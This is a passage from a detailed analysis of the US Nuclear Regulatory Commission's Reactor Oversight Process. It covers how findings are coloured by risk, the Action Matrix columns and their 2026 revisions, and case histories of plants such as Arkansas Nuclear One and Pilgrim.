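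The 2024 edition of the NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* bars managers from turning to Appendix M simply because another method's result seems too high or too low. They should instead keep the colour and ask for an exception to the Action Matrix, so that the agency openly changes its response without altering the measurement. Without this rule, the numerical thresholds would mean little, because either side could argue for a more convenient method whenever it disliked the result.

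### Uncertainty near a threshold

In the generator example, a 60-day fault adds 9.9 accidents per million years and is White, while a 61-day fault adds 10.03 and is Yellow. Nobody can estimate the frequency of such rare accidents that precisely.

The NRC answers that each colour covers a tenfold range, which leaves room for variation in the assumptions. It relies on the panel to understand which assumptions matter most and to consider evidence that the model leaves out. It also accepts more uncertainty here than in a licensing decision, because a finding concerns a past fault that the licensee has usually corrected, while a licensing decision can affect a plant's risk for the rest of its life.

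The wide ranges protect against errors in the estimate less than they seem to. Suppose the true value could be twice the estimate or half of it, which would not be a large error for a risk model. The colour of a White finding is then certain only if the estimate is between 2 and 5 accidents per million years. If White findings were spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, about 60 per cent would fall outside those limits. The NRC's last argument is stronger. If the purpose is to decide how much extra inspection a plant needs, an error of one colour does limited harm, provided the errors do not all go in the same direction.

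The agency tries to prevent such a bias. Its analysts should make each assumption as realistic as they can, and they must not offset an optimistic assumption with a pessimistic one. They may use a worst case to show that a disputed factor does not change the colour.

### Disputes over recovery by operators

Many equipment failures won't lead to an accident if someone acts in time. An operator might start a generator by hand or connect a portable pump. The operator's chance of success is hard to estimate because it depends on training, stress, lighting, access and the time available. Yet it can affect the finding's colour more than any fact about the equipment.

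If the 90-day generator fault matters only when operators also fail to start the machine by hand, the result depends almost entirely on how often analysts expect operators to fail.

| Assumed chance that operators fail | Added accidents per million years | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no credit for recovery) | 14.8 | Yellow |
| 50% | 7.4 | White |
| 5% | 0.7 | Green |

A licensee that has trained its staff for the task can reasonably argue for 5 per cent, but an NRC analyst can reasonably object that nobody has ever done it in the dark, with alarms sounding, after the plant has lost outside power. No experiment is likely to settle the disagreement before the final letter is due.

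The NRC says its staff must explain their assumptions and consider the licensee's evidence, but do not need "proof" of every assumption. They use the "best available information", meaning information that is accessible and ready for use when they make the decision. In December 2024 the agency added a guide to judging whether information meets that standard (*Change Notice 24-044*, 2024). The guide should help the panel exclude a late, unfinished analysis from the licensee, but the panel can't use it to determine whether operators would have succeeded.

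A preliminary colour can change after the licensee responds, as it did at Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant. In March 2013 a temporary lifting frame collapsed while workers were moving a generator part weighing more than 500 tons. The accident killed one worker, cut off outside power to Unit 1, which was already shut down for refuelling, and caused Unit 2 to scram. A year later the NRC proposed a Red finding for Unit 1 and a Yellow one for Unit 2. The licensee, Entergy, presented its case at a regulatory conference, and in June 2014 the NRC made both findings Yellow. The change came from a new assessment of the risk, so the preliminary colour of even a very serious event can depend on contestable analysis. The reduction doesn't show that the NRC gave in to pressure, since a conference is supposed to correct mistakes.

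### Causes that the calculation leaves out

A risk model can show what happens if a pump fails, but not why the licensee's staff neglected it or what else they may be neglecting. The NRC acknowledges that its models are approximations and cannot fully specify things like how equipment fails, when events happen or what harmful actions operators take by mistake. Poor management can make many failures more likely at once, but a finding covers only the equipment affected by one identified deficiency.

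The rule on separate findings makes this limitation more serious. If one deficiency damages several pieces of equipment, analysts assess the combined effect. If two independent deficiencies coexist, they assess each as though the other did not exist. In Lochbaum's example of the five water systems, losing the second system raises the chance of core damage after a loss of feedwater by about 0.8 percentage points, and losing the third raises it by about 1.9 points. Losing both raises it by 8.2 points, about three times the sum of the separate increases.

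The colours of the two findings would therefore understate the danger to the plant, and they would also depend on how inspectors described the cause. Analysts would count the whole 8.2 points if a single bad maintenance procedure disabled both systems, but would count 0.8 and 1.9 separately if two bad procedures did, even if the same overworked department wrote both. The NRC instructs staff not to word a deficiency so narrowly that they leave out part of its risk, but inspectors are also supposed to avoid blaming the organisation as a whole.

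The agency replies that the Action Matrix is meant to add up the effects of separate findings, and its managers can depart from the matrix if the result seems wrong. It also deliberately left out general judgements about management because they had made the older ratings so subjective, which is a fair reason to keep them out of the calculation. But adding up colours is a crude substitute for calculating a combined risk, and two Green findings remain Green even if they were dangerous together.

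### Delay and the licensee's advantage in argument

The NRC wants to assign colours early enough for them to be useful in its quarterly reviews of each plant, but 255 days is more than eight months, so a plant's public rating can lag well behind its condition. An undated draft of the NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* mentions an earlier goal of 90 days, although that period may not have started at the same point. The Arkansas findings took almost 15 months from the accident to the final letter.

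A slow determination leaves the licensee uncertain, holds up the inspection of its repairs, makes the agency's assessment of the plant out of date and wastes staff time, according to *Best Available Information Decision Guide*, a presentation for an NRC public meeting (Garmoe, 2024). A review in about 2022 looked for ways to finish sooner and recommended that staff make better use of the guidance on available information. The choice call and approval by email should also help, though mostly with findings that cause little disagreement. The cases that take longest tend to involve difficult analysis or serious consequences, and these still need the full procedure.

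The NRC has concluded from experience that extra rounds of analysis often change its response too little to justify the resources they take. It therefore allows staff to stop refining an estimate, acknowledge what they don't know and decide. This is sensible for a choice between Green and White, but harder to do when a licensee facing a Red finding offers another study that might lower it.

A licensee has considerable advantages in such a dispute. It knows its own plant, employs the operators whose actions are in question and can pay consultants to examine one finding in detail, while the NRC's analysts have other cases. It can put its arguments to those analysts before the preliminary letter, at the conference and possibly on appeal. It has little reason to volunteer an analysis that would make the finding worse, whereas the NRC's staff have to justify every grade above Green.

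The NRC replies that the decision belongs to its staff alone and that their discussions with a licensee are not a negotiation. The deadlines, the second analyst and the four-member panel make it harder for a licensee to win just by persisting. Publishing the reasons for each decision should also discourage weak arguments.

But few outsiders can test those reasons. The NRC has restricted public access to its models of individual plants since the attacks of September 2001, and it concedes that this has reduced the public's ability to discuss plant-specific risk. A resident who thinks the agency gave operators too much credit can read the final letter, but can't run the model with a different assumption to see whether a White finding should have been Yellow.

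## Setting the regulator's response: the Action Matrix

Once a finding or an indicator has a colour, NRC staff enter it in the Action Matrix, the table that sets the agency's response to each plant. A plant in Column 1 receives only the baseline inspections, and a plant in Column 5 may not operate. In May 2026 the NRC changed the criteria for the columns in between. It stopped adding up White inputs, so a plant can now have any number of them without leaving Column 2. It also stopped counting White findings that the licensee itself identified.

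### The five columns

The table below follows the NRC's manual chapter on rating plants, in the version in force since 14 May 2026.

| Column | What puts a plant there | NRC inspection | What the licensee must do | Who meets its managers | Further steps open to the NRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only Green inputs, or White findings that the licensee identified | Baseline | Correct problems through its own programme | Nobody specially | None |
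| 2. Regulatory response | Any other White inputs | Baseline and procedure 95001 | Analyse the causes and correct them | A regional branch chief or division director | None |
| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow input | Baseline and procedure 95002 | The same, and check whether its safety culture contributed | The regional administrator | None |
| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more Yellow inputs, or one Red | Baseline and procedure 95003 | Carry out an improvement plan and commission an outside assessment of its safety culture | The executive director for operations, who heads the NRC's staff, and the Commissioners, normally within six months | A confirmatory action letter (always), demands for information, and orders up to a shutdown |
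| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC's judgement that it can no longer rely on the licensee | Set under chapter 0350 | Stay shut down and commission an outside assessment of its safety culture | The executive director and the Commissioners | An order to modify, suspend or revoke the licence |

NRC managers place a plant in Column 5 when they lack "reasonable assurance" that the licensee can or will protect the public. No count of colours puts it there automatically. The chapter gives three examples: several serious violations, a loss of confidence that the licensee can run the plant within its design, and a pattern of managers failing to fix significant problems. The NRC would normally complete a 95003 inspection first, but it doesn't have to.

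More senior officials take over as the column number rises. A division director signs the yearly assessment letter for a plant in Column 2, and the regional administrator signs it for one in Column 3 or 4. If security problems move a plant to a higher column, the NRC informs the state governor. From Column 3 upwards, it informs Congress and the Department of Homeland Security too.

### Three White inputs under the old and new rules

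Under the NRC's 2023 version of the chapter, a cornerstone was "degraded" if it had one Yellow input or at least three White inputs at the same time. A plant was placed in Column 3 if it had one degraded cornerstone, or three White inputs anywhere in one of the three broad performance areas, such as reactor safety.

Suppose a plant has a White indicator for unplanned scrams, a White finding about an emergency generator and a White finding about a cooling pump. All three belong to reactor safety, so the 2023 rules would put the plant in Column 3. The licensee would have to look for causes common to all three problems and ask whether its safety culture had contributed. The NRC would carry out a 95002 inspection, and the regional administrator would then meet the licensee's senior managers, normally in public.

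Under the 2026 rules, the same plant is in Column 2. The NRC does the lighter 95001 inspection, and a branch chief can discuss the results with the licensee by telephone. The licensee still has to analyse the generator and the pump together, because both belong to the mitigating systems cornerstone, but it doesn't have to include the scrams, which belong to initiating events.

The next table gives the column for this and other combinations.

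| The plant's inputs | 2023 rules | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three White findings in one cornerstone, none identified by the licensee | 3 | 2 |
| Three White findings in one cornerstone, all identified by the licensee | 3 | 1 |
| Four White inputs, three of them in one cornerstone for more than five quarters | 4 | 2 |
| Three White inputs in one cornerstone and a Yellow in another | 4 | 3 |
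| One Yellow input for more than five quarters, with a White alongside it | 4 | 3 |
| Two Yellow inputs, or one Red | 4 | 4 |

The middle rows show a change that received little attention. The 2023 rules also sent a plant to Column 4 if two cornerstones were degraded at once, or if one stayed degraded for more than five quarters while the plant had a further problem. The 2026 chapter keeps only the Yellow and Red routes, so a plant that takes too long to fix a Yellow problem and then receives a White finding no longer moves up to Column 4. In the paper proposing the new matrix, the staff told the Commissioners that the entry criteria for Column 4 would stay the same, and listed only the Yellow and Red routes.

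Some of the old wording remains. Column 4 still has "repetitive" in its name, and the chapter has instructions for regional staff to follow when a plant is about to reach a "repetitive degraded cornerstone", a term it no longer defines.

### Why the Commission stopped adding up White inputs

The NRC staff made the proposal in June 2025 in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (SECY-25-0045). They argued that a White input has only low to moderate significance, and that each one should lead to its own response instead of combining with others to move the plant into a higher column. The NRC already treated Green findings this way. The 95001 procedure allows more inspection when there are several White inputs, and avoiding the larger 95002 inspection would free staff for other work. The paper also cited Executive Order 14300 and the ADVANCE Act, which calls for inspection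 in proportion to safety significance.

The main evidence was that no plant had moved to Column 3 by accumulating White inputs since 2015. Crowell drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*. He argued that three White findings in one performance area suggest a decline that needs more oversight, and that if no plant has had that many, the rule may be working as intended.

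Crowell's argument is stronger. If no plant reached the threshold in ten years, the rule led to no 95002 inspections in that time, and dropping it would not have avoided any. The old rule may still have had a drawback, because a licensee with two White inputs had good reason to contest a third, but the staff did not argue this.

The ten-year record also began just as the NRC made the threshold harder to reach. An entry about the Perry plant in the NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* shows that in 2011 two White inputs in one cornerstone were enough for Column 3. The agency raised the number to three in December 2015, which partly explains why there have been no cases since. The staff wrote that their proposal would bring the treatment of White inputs closer to what the designers of the process had envisioned, but the NRC's practice had been stricter in the earlier years.

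The comparison with Green findings is weak when the grades come from a risk model. A Green finding can add almost nothing to a plant's core damage frequency, so ten of them may not matter. A White finding adds between 1 and 10 accidents per million years. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 3.2, and three findings of that size add about 9.5, just short of the Yellow threshold of 10. Three near the top would add almost 30. Treating three Whites like one Yellow therefore matched the risk scale fairly well. It may have been lenient, because faults that exist together can add more risk than the sum of their separate effects.

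The NRC has defended grading findings separately by saying that the Action Matrix adds up their effects. Since May 2026, the matrix has done so only for Yellow findings.

*Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* supported the aim but described the decision as premature. If licensees got credit for the White findings they identified themselves, so few other White findings might remain that three of them would be a reliable sign of decline. The NRC was also about to change how it screened findings. Marzano wanted the staff to work out the combined effect of all the changes before the Commission decided on this one.

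Later events support the request. In March 2026 the Commission approved the new more-than-minor test and the inspection cuts that Herrera set out for the staff, and in August the NRC removed some of the grounds for White findings in radiation safety. Each of these changes can reduce the number of White findings even if the plants do not improve.

In December 2025, Commissioner Nieh gave a more fundamental reason for the change: the process "was not designed to be a predictive program" (*Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, 2025). Nieh relied on resident inspectors to notice a decline and tell the licensee's managers, with the problem-resolution inspections as a further safeguard, but the Commission cut those inspections back three months later.

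The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) lists Nieh and Weaver as approving the staff's whole package. Wright joined them in approving the change to White inputs, which passed three to two over Crowell and Marzano. In its decision memorandum of 26 January 2026, the Commission gave no reasons, but it told the staff to use data to support any later cuts in inspection and to make sure that they can still find declines in performance "as early as possible". Crowell had asked for this in his vote, in almost the same words.

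The staff acknowledged that a plant with persistent problems might now stay in Column 2 longer than it should, and that nobody would independently check whether its safety culture was to blame. They proposed using a separate inspection procedure, 93100, where that seemed necessary. The revised 95001 procedure explains how to use 93100 if inspectors identify a safety culture problem, according to the NRC (2026). Inspectors must therefore notice the problem first, whereas they examine safety culture in every 95002 inspection.

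### White findings that the licensee identified

The other change to the treatment of White findings, which all five Commissioners approved, allows a licensee to stay in Column 1 if it finds the problem itself. The NRC's staff wanted licensees to look harder for faults in safety equipment and repair them before an emergency. The licensee must still analyse the cause, and NRC inspectors review that work as one of their yearly samples under the problem-resolution procedure. This review takes less effort than a 95001 inspection.

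The change affects few cases. The staff counted 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024, and estimated that licensees had identified about 20 per cent of the White ones. Even if all 84 had been White, licensees would have identified only about 17 of them nationwide. The 20 per cent estimate is rough because inspection reports did not always make clear who had found the problem.

It is uncertain whether the credit will change licensees' behaviour. The staff noted that licensees already have a duty to find and correct such problems, so a reward may not be necessary. They also expected disputes over who deserves the credit. The Commission responded by ordering a clear definition of a licensee-identified White finding.

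Since 18 May 2026, the definition has also included findings that result from what the NRC calls "a good questioning attitude by plant staff". An operator who discovers a blocked pipe by asking why a gauge reads slightly low might now earn the licensee credit. NEI's task force supported this change at a public meeting with the NRC in 2025. Rewarding curiosity is sensible, but an inspector can find it hard to tell whether staff found a fault by questioning or because it had become obvious. That judgment can now decide whether the plant is in Column 1 or Column 2.

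The credit doesn't extend to Yellow or Red findings, except under an older rule for design errors. An "old design issue" stays out of the matrix whatever its colour if it meets four conditions:

- The licensee found it through a voluntary review.
- The licensee corrects it within a reasonable time, and looks for similar errors.
- Its normal tests and checks were unlikely to have revealed it.
- It doesn't reflect how the licensee works today.

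The NRC still carries out a 95001 inspection for a White error of this kind and a 95002 inspection for a Yellow or Red one.

Column 1 has become harder for the public to interpret, because a plant with three licensee-identified White findings can now be in it. The matrix still describes plants in that column as fully meeting the cornerstone objectives, but in the significance determination process, a White finding means that the plant met them with some loss of safety margin.

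### When an input starts to count

A finding can take months to receive its final colour, so the NRC backdates it. The finding normally counts from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors held the exit meeting, where they present their results to the licensee. If inspectors describe a problem at an exit meeting in May and the NRC rates it White in August, it counts as a White input from 1 April.

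The NRC's own example shows how much this can matter:

1. At the start of the year a plant is in Column 3 because of a Yellow finding.
2. In the middle of the first quarter the licensee passes its supplemental inspection, and the finding closes.
3. In March a different team of inspectors tells the licensee at an exit meeting about another problem, which may be worse than Green.
4. Near the end of June the NRC makes the new finding Yellow.

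The second finding counts from 1 January because its exit meeting took place in the first quarter. The first finding was still open on that date, so the plant had two Yellow inputs at once. The plant moves to Column 4 as of that date, and the NRC has to schedule a 95003 inspection, even though the licensee had already resolved the first problem.

If the exit meeting had slipped from late March to early April, the second finding would have counted from 1 April. The two findings would not have overlapped, and the plant would have returned to Column 3 with a 95002 inspection. Moving an exit meeting by a few days can therefore decide whether the licensee has to appear before the Commissioners.

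Backdating still has a good purpose. The NRC can take up to 255 days to make a finding final. If the finding counted only from that day, a licensee could avoid an overlap by prolonging the argument about the second finding's colour until it had closed the first finding. For the same reason, a finding remains in the matrix while the licensee appeals against it. The odd result in the example comes from rounding back to the start of the quarter. The NRC could have avoided it by counting the finding from the date of the exit meeting.

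Indicators also count from the first day of the quarter they describe, but the plant doesn't change columns until the licensee has submitted the final figures and the NRC has reviewed and posted them.

NRC staff must also avoid counting one failure twice. Suppose a generator breakdown leads to a Yellow finding and also turns the performance index for emergency power Yellow. Two Yellow inputs would put the plant in Column 4, so the staff recalculate the index without the breakdown. If the index is still Yellow, both inputs count, because the licensee has other problems with the same equipment. If it is Green, only the finding counts.

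### Getting out of a column

A plant leaves Column 2 or 3 when the licensee passes the supplemental inspection for the highest column the plant reached. Until May 2023, a finding also had to stay in the matrix for four quarters. The NRC dropped that requirement, so a plant can now leave sooner if the licensee fixes the problem quickly. Once the NRC has issued its report and a letter confirming the change, the finding stops counting as of the date of the exit meeting. If the licensee fails the inspection, the finding stays open and the NRC schedules another inspection.

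The three supplemental inspections differ in how far the NRC relies on the licensee's own analysis.

In a 95001 inspection, NRC inspectors review the licensee's account of what caused the White input and how the licensee has responded. In a 95002 inspection, they also investigate independently how far the problem extends, such as whether other pumps contain the same faulty part. If they find that weaknesses in safety culture contributed and the licensee missed this, the NRC may ask for an assessment by qualified people from outside the areas concerned. The regional office also considers sending an additional problem-resolution team.

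A 95003 inspection examines the breadth and depth of the licensee's problems and includes the NRC's own assessment of safety culture. Inspectors can instead rely on the outside assessment the licensee commissioned, but only after checking its methods and how well the assessors carried it out. The region should consider starting some of the inspection before the licensee finishes its analysis, so managers can decide early whether the plant is fit to keep running.

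Passing the 95003 inspection isn't enough to release a plant from Column 4. The NRC also issues a confirmatory action letter, which lists the licensee's commitments and identifies those it must fulfil before the plant can leave the column. The plant stays there until inspectors have confirmed that work, even if it has no open inputs left. NRC managers look for signs of lasting improvement, such as the absence of the same weaknesses in new events and findings. According to the chapter, real improvement typically takes longer than several quarters.

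After that, the plant goes to whichever column its current inputs indicate, which may be Column 1. For up to two years, the region can keep some of the closer oversight in place, including yearly public meetings, site visits by senior managers and up to 200 hours of additional inspection. The NRC added this period after it had repeatedly needed special permission to keep closely watching plants whose inputs had improved.

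A plant can stay in Column 2 indefinitely as long as it gets no Yellow or Red input. Once a plant has been in Column 3 for three years, the Commissioners may invite the licensee to explain itself, and the NRC must state in its yearly assessment letter why the plant is still there.

The Commission also used to hold a public meeting every year on the agency's annual review of plants. Since May 2026, it has had to hold one for reactors only if a plant has entered Column 4, has spent three years in Column 3, or is under the process for troubled plants that are shut down. The staff said that preparing for a meeting with no such plant to discuss wasted effort, but conceded that the public would lose a forum on overall trends in oversight.

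### Cross-cutting issues and safety culture

Some weaknesses produce many small findings before they produce a serious one. The NRC tries to detect these weaknesses by assigning findings to the three cross-cutting areas. Twice a year, the regional office counts each site's findings from the previous 12 months. A site has a "theme" if at least 20 findings involve human performance or at least 12 involve identifying and fixing problems. If the same theme appears in three consecutive reviews, the NRC opens a "cross-cutting issue".

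The third area, workers' willingness to raise concerns, has a much lower threshold. Any one of three things is enough: a single finding that shows more than one person was affected, a formal NRC letter warning that workers are afraid to raise concerns, or serious enforcement action over discrimination. The NRC looks back over 18 months and opens an issue at the fourth consecutive review, because such problems take longer to correct.

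A cross-cutting issue leads to follow-up inspection but doesn't move a plant to another column. If the issue persists, the NRC can ask for a written response, a public meeting or an assessment of the site's safety culture. If none of that works, senior NRC officials may meet the licensee's board of directors.

In May 2026 the NRC simplified this system, and inspectors now assign each finding only to one of the three areas. Until then, they also chose one of 23 "aspects" within the areas, and six findings with the same aspect also made a theme. Inspectors and licensees spent a lot of time arguing over which aspect applied, since an event often has several causes.

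From 2015, by the staff's count, sites crossed the area thresholds 12 times and the aspect threshold six times, but the NRC opened only two cross-cutting issues. Before 2015, four findings with the same aspect had been enough for a theme. Under that rule there would have been 89 themes. The staff concluded that licensees were correcting these weaknesses without the NRC's help, but some inspectors thought the thresholds were too high.

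The staff nevertheless advised against abolishing the system, because an NRC review of safety culture had found that sites with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within the next year, and nearly twice as likely to have an event that brought the plant closer to core damage. This doesn't prove that the small failings caused the larger ones, because a badly run site may produce both. Either way, a large number of small findings is useful as an early warning that a site needs a closer look.

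This evidence also weakens the argument that each finding should be assessed separately. The NRC's own data indicate that an accumulation of mostly Green findings can predict decline, but since May, accumulating White findings has not changed a plant's column.

The new more-than-minor test will make themes harder to detect. The NRC expected that many findings it used to rate Green might become minor, and minor deficiencies don't count toward a theme. Suppose a site would have had 24 human performance findings in a year. If a third of them become minor, it has 16, which is below the threshold of 20, so it has no theme even though its workers have made just as many mistakes. The 2026 chapter keeps the thresholds at 20 and 12, but the Commission has told the staff to re-examine them or propose another objective test.

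The Commissioners disagreed about whether to seek an objective test of safety culture. Wright (2025), in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, called the existing programme too subjective and asked the staff to look for objective ways to evaluate safety culture. Nieh warned against trying, because the agency has few behavioural science specialists and because other organisations, including industry bodies, follow safety culture more closely. Crowell joined Wright in voting against the simplified system, but valued the existing programme for giving early signs of decline.

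### Deviations and the process for shut-down plants

NRC managers can depart from the response the matrix prescribes. The regional office writes a memorandum describing the plant's problems, the response the matrix requires and the one it wants instead. The director of the reactor office must agree, the executive director for operations must approve, and the Commissioners must be told. The NRC then publishes the memorandum. Such a deviation can make the response stronger or weaker, but it should not change the plant's column, so the public can see both the rating and the exception. The agency's list, last updated in March 2021, has 23 deviations since 2000, the latest from February 2015.

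The NRC can adjust its response in some ways without a deviation from the Action Matrix. If a licensee doesn't take the steps expected under the chapter, inspectors can widen the supplemental inspection. The region can also put more effort into a technical question unrelated to the licensee's performance.

A separate process under Manual Chapter 0350 covers plants that are shut down with serious problems. Many baseline inspections and indicators make little sense for a reactor that isn't running, and the main question is what the licensee must do before it can restart. Four conditions normally have to be met:

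- The plant is in Column 4 or 5, or has had a significant operational event.
- It has shut down, or the licensee has committed to shutting it down, to deal with the problems.
- A regulatory hold, such as an NRC order, is in effect.
- NRC managers decide to use the process.

A special NRC panel then oversees the plant in place of the normal assessment process. Inspectors work through a restart checklist, and the panel holds periodic public meetings. When the licensee has met the conditions, the regional administrator authorises the restart by letter, in some cases with the approval of the Commissioners or the executive director. The plant later returns to the Action Matrix, again with up to two years of closer attention.

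The chapter describes two hypothetical Column 4 plants that their licensees shut down voluntarily. Both receive a confirmatory action letter. One stays under the matrix, and the other moves to chapter 0350 after managers decide that it meets the conditions for that process and that the process is appropriate. A licensee in this position therefore can't tell from the colours alone which kind of oversight it will face.

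### Predictability against discretion

The NRC designed the Action Matrix to prevent a return to the inconsistency of the Watch List. The matrix largely achieves this for Columns 1 to 4. A licensee with one Yellow finding knows which inspection to expect and who will attend the meeting. Anyone can check whether the NRC followed the matrix, except on security, where the agency doesn't publish the number or colour of findings.

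NRC managers have the most discretion over the plants with the worst problems. They decide whether to order a plant in Column 4 to shut down, whether it has improved enough to leave that column, and whether to declare its performance unacceptable. This discretion seems right, because a rule that closed a plant automatically after a second Red finding would do so even if the licensee had already repaired the fault, and such cases are too rare to justify much confidence in a formula. The drawback is that licensees and politicians are likely to put the most pressure on the agency in these same cases.

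Fixed rules also make the colour assigned to each finding more important. Before May 2026, a plant with two White inputs in the same area would have moved to Column 3 whether its next finding was White or Yellow. Now it stays in Column 2 if the finding is White and moves to Column 3 if it is Yellow. The new matrix is simpler, but more of its results depend on a single estimate, because an analyst's assumption about when a generator stopped working can determine whether a finding is White or Yellow.

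The change to White inputs also reversed the default. Under the 2023 rules, a third White input in one area automatically brought a deeper inspection, and a manager who thought it unnecessary had to obtain a deviation. Now the lighter response is automatic. The staff point out that the NRC can still deviate if a plant with many White inputs needs more attention, but a regional administrator would have to persuade two senior officials that the standard response was too weak, and the reasons would be public for the licensee to see. Officials usually follow the default, especially when they are short of staff, so plants with several White inputs will probably get less scrutiny than under the 2023 rules.

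The rules may also become easier to change. For about ten years the staff have needed the Commission's approval for major changes to the oversight process. Nieh argued that the staff now understand risk-informed regulation well enough to maintain the process themselves. In January 2026 the Commission told the staff to rewrite the governing directive once it had decided on the larger set of revisions. Under the new directive, the staff will only have to inform the Commissioners of changes that used to require a vote.

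## How the graded response has worked since 2000

Most reactors have spent most of their time in Column 1. *Reactor Performance* (2024), a table from the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, gives the average column of 106 reactors from late 2000 to the end of 2023. The overall average was 1.22. Each quarter outside Column 1 counts as 2 or more in the average, so reactors must have been in Column 1 at least 78 per cent of the time.

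If each reactor counts equally, the 16 with the worst averages accounted for about 42 per cent of all the steps above Column 1. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska had the worst average, at 2.28. LaSalle Unit 1 in Illinois never left Column 1 in 23 years.

The ratings have since improved. For 2025 the NRC (2026) put 90 of the 95 reactors in Column 1 and five in Column 2, an average of 1.05. The five were Hope Creek in New Jersey, South Texas Unit 2, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, and both reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee. The ratings probably changed little in the first half of 2026. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) lists three White findings for that period, and no Yellow or Red findings since at least the start of 2023. Since May 2026 only a Yellow or Red input can move a plant beyond Column 2, so a plant could have been in Column 3 at the end of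 June only because of a Yellow or Red performance indicator.

Some of the improvement comes from the rule changes of 2015 and 2023, which made Column 3 harder to reach and let plants leave Columns 2 and 3 sooner. Both changes lower the average even if the plants perform no better.

No plant appears ever to have been in Column 5. In practice, the NRC has used chapter 0350, its separate process for shut-down plants, to do what the designers intended Column 5 to do. Lochbaum cites Fort Calhoun, which was shut from April 2011 to December 2013, to show that the Reactor Oversight Process can keep a failing plant closed, but the NRC oversaw that shutdown under chapter 0350. It had also used chapter 0350 at Davis-Besse, whose ratings were Green until workers found a deep corrosion hole in the reactor vessel's lid in 2002.

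### Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim

Two plants owned by Entergy reached Column 4 in the same year by different routes.

| Step | Arkansas Nuclear One (two reactors) | Pilgrim, Massachusetts (one reactor) |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | March 2013: a generator part falls | 2013: repeated unplanned scrams |
| Column 3 | 2014, after a Yellow finding at each reactor | Early 2014, after two White indicators |
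| Column 4 | March 2015, after a second Yellow finding at each reactor | September 2015, after a further White finding |
| 95003 inspection | Early 2016 | Three stages, January 2016 to January 2017 |
| Confirmatory action letter | June 2016 | August 2017 |
| Return to Column 1 | June 2018 | March 2019 |

At Arkansas the second pair of Yellow findings came out of the first accident. The falling generator part broke a fire main, and the water got past barriers that should have kept floods away from safety equipment. Inspectors and plant staff investigated and found many unsealed openings. In January 2015 the NRC rated the weak flood protection Yellow at both reactors. Each then had two Yellow findings, which put it in Column 4.

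The 95003 inspectors looked for the cause of both problems and traced the decline partly to staff cuts that Entergy had made in 2007 without reducing the workload to match. Entergy committed to a list of improvements, and NRC inspectors spent two years checking them before the plant returned to Column 1.

After the accident, the process worked much as its designers intended. The response grew with each finding, and the deeper inspection identified a cause that no single finding had shown. But the response came late, only after a fatal accident had exposed the problem. The openings had existed for years without either the licensee or the baseline inspections revealing how serious they were, and the staff cuts were about eight years old when the plant entered Column 4.

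For the 2026 revision, King's staff proposed dropping the separate procedure for inspecting flood protection and moving its content into the procedures for bad weather and equipment walkdowns. They argued that the procedures overlapped and that those they wanted to drop had generally revealed few problems. But the flood procedure had also revealed too few of the many problems at Arkansas. Few findings can mean either that plants are sound or that the inspection is weak.

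Pilgrim declined more gradually. Its scrams in 2013 turned two indicators White, and at the time two White inputs in one cornerstone led to Column 3. After a 95002 inspection in late 2014, the NRC decided that Entergy had not properly addressed the causes and kept the matter open. In January 2015 a winter storm cut the plant's outside power, and the reactor scrammed. One of the reactor's pressure relief valves failed to open when operators tried to use it. Inspectors then found that a similar valve had failed in February 2013 and that plant staff had not recognised the failure. This led to a White finding, which moved the plant to Column 4.

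In October 2015 Entergy announced that it would close Pilgrim by June 2019 because the plant was losing money. The NRC still completed its 95003 inspection. About 20 inspectors spent three weeks at the site for the last and largest stage. During that stage the team leader wrote in an internal email that the plant's staff were overwhelmed by running the station. The NRC sent the email to a local activist by mistake. Pilgrim returned to Column 1 in March 2019 and closed permanently on 31 May.

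The indicators gave an early warning, and the 95002 inspectors were right not to accept the licensee's first attempt to fix its performance. They did not find the valve problem, which had been present for nearly two years when the storm struck. The NRC oversaw the plant much more closely during its years in Column 4, but the plant had little time left to benefit from the improvements.

Pilgrim reached Column 4 on White inputs alone. Under the rules in force since May 2026, the same record would leave it in Column 2, with 95001 inspections and no automatic review of its safety culture. Arkansas would still reach Column 4, because it had two Yellow findings at each reactor. The new matrix therefore keeps the strong response to a serious fault but drops it for a plant that declines through a series of moderate ones.

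A single fault can escalate the NRC's response quickly, as it did at Browns Ferry Unit 1 in Alabama. In October 2010 workers found that a valve in an emergency cooling line would not open, and it had probably been that way for more than a year. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the licensee, blamed a manufacturing defect. The NRC concluded that better testing would have revealed the failure, and in May 2011 it issued a Red finding, which was enough on its own to place the unit in Column 4.

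In September 2010, a month before the discovery, the NRC had approved a deviation so that all three Browns Ferry reactors could stay in Column 3 for another quarter. The NRC's list of deviations gives part of the reason. The licensee had announced that it was ready for its 95002 inspection, but the site was busy and the regional office had too much other work. An earlier inspection might well have missed the valve, since its purpose was to examine other problems. Still, the case shows that the regulator may not have enough staff to do a required inspection on time.

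### How often the NRC has departed from the matrix

Of the 23 deviations on the NRC's list, 17 increased oversight and six reduced, waived or delayed it. The 17 increases cover nine sites, because the agency renewed several of the deviations. Indian Point in New York accounts for six of the 17.

Many of the increases dealt with problems that the colours did not measure, but that managers thought needed more attention than the plant's column provided. The NRC watched Indian Point and Vermont Yankee more closely because radioactive water had reached the groundwater. At Seabrook in New Hampshire, a chemical reaction was weakening the concrete. At Salem and Hope Creek in New Jersey, the agency was worried about workers' willingness to raise concerns, and at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, about inattentive guards. San Onofre in California had long-standing weaknesses in human performance and in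 fixing problems, and a sharp rise in allegations.

Another group of cases involved plants that had just left a high column or oversight under chapter 0350. The NRC had closed their findings but doubted that the improvement would last. Because of these cases, the ordinary rules now allow a period of extra oversight.

The reductions were mostly for cases where the matrix seemed to call for a stronger response than the risk justified. In 2006, Waterford in Louisiana had a Red indicator for one safety system and a Yellow indicator for another, which called for a Column 4 response. NRC staff worked out that the actual risk was in the Green range and gave the plant the Column 1 response. Both were unavailability indicators, a type the agency replaced that year.

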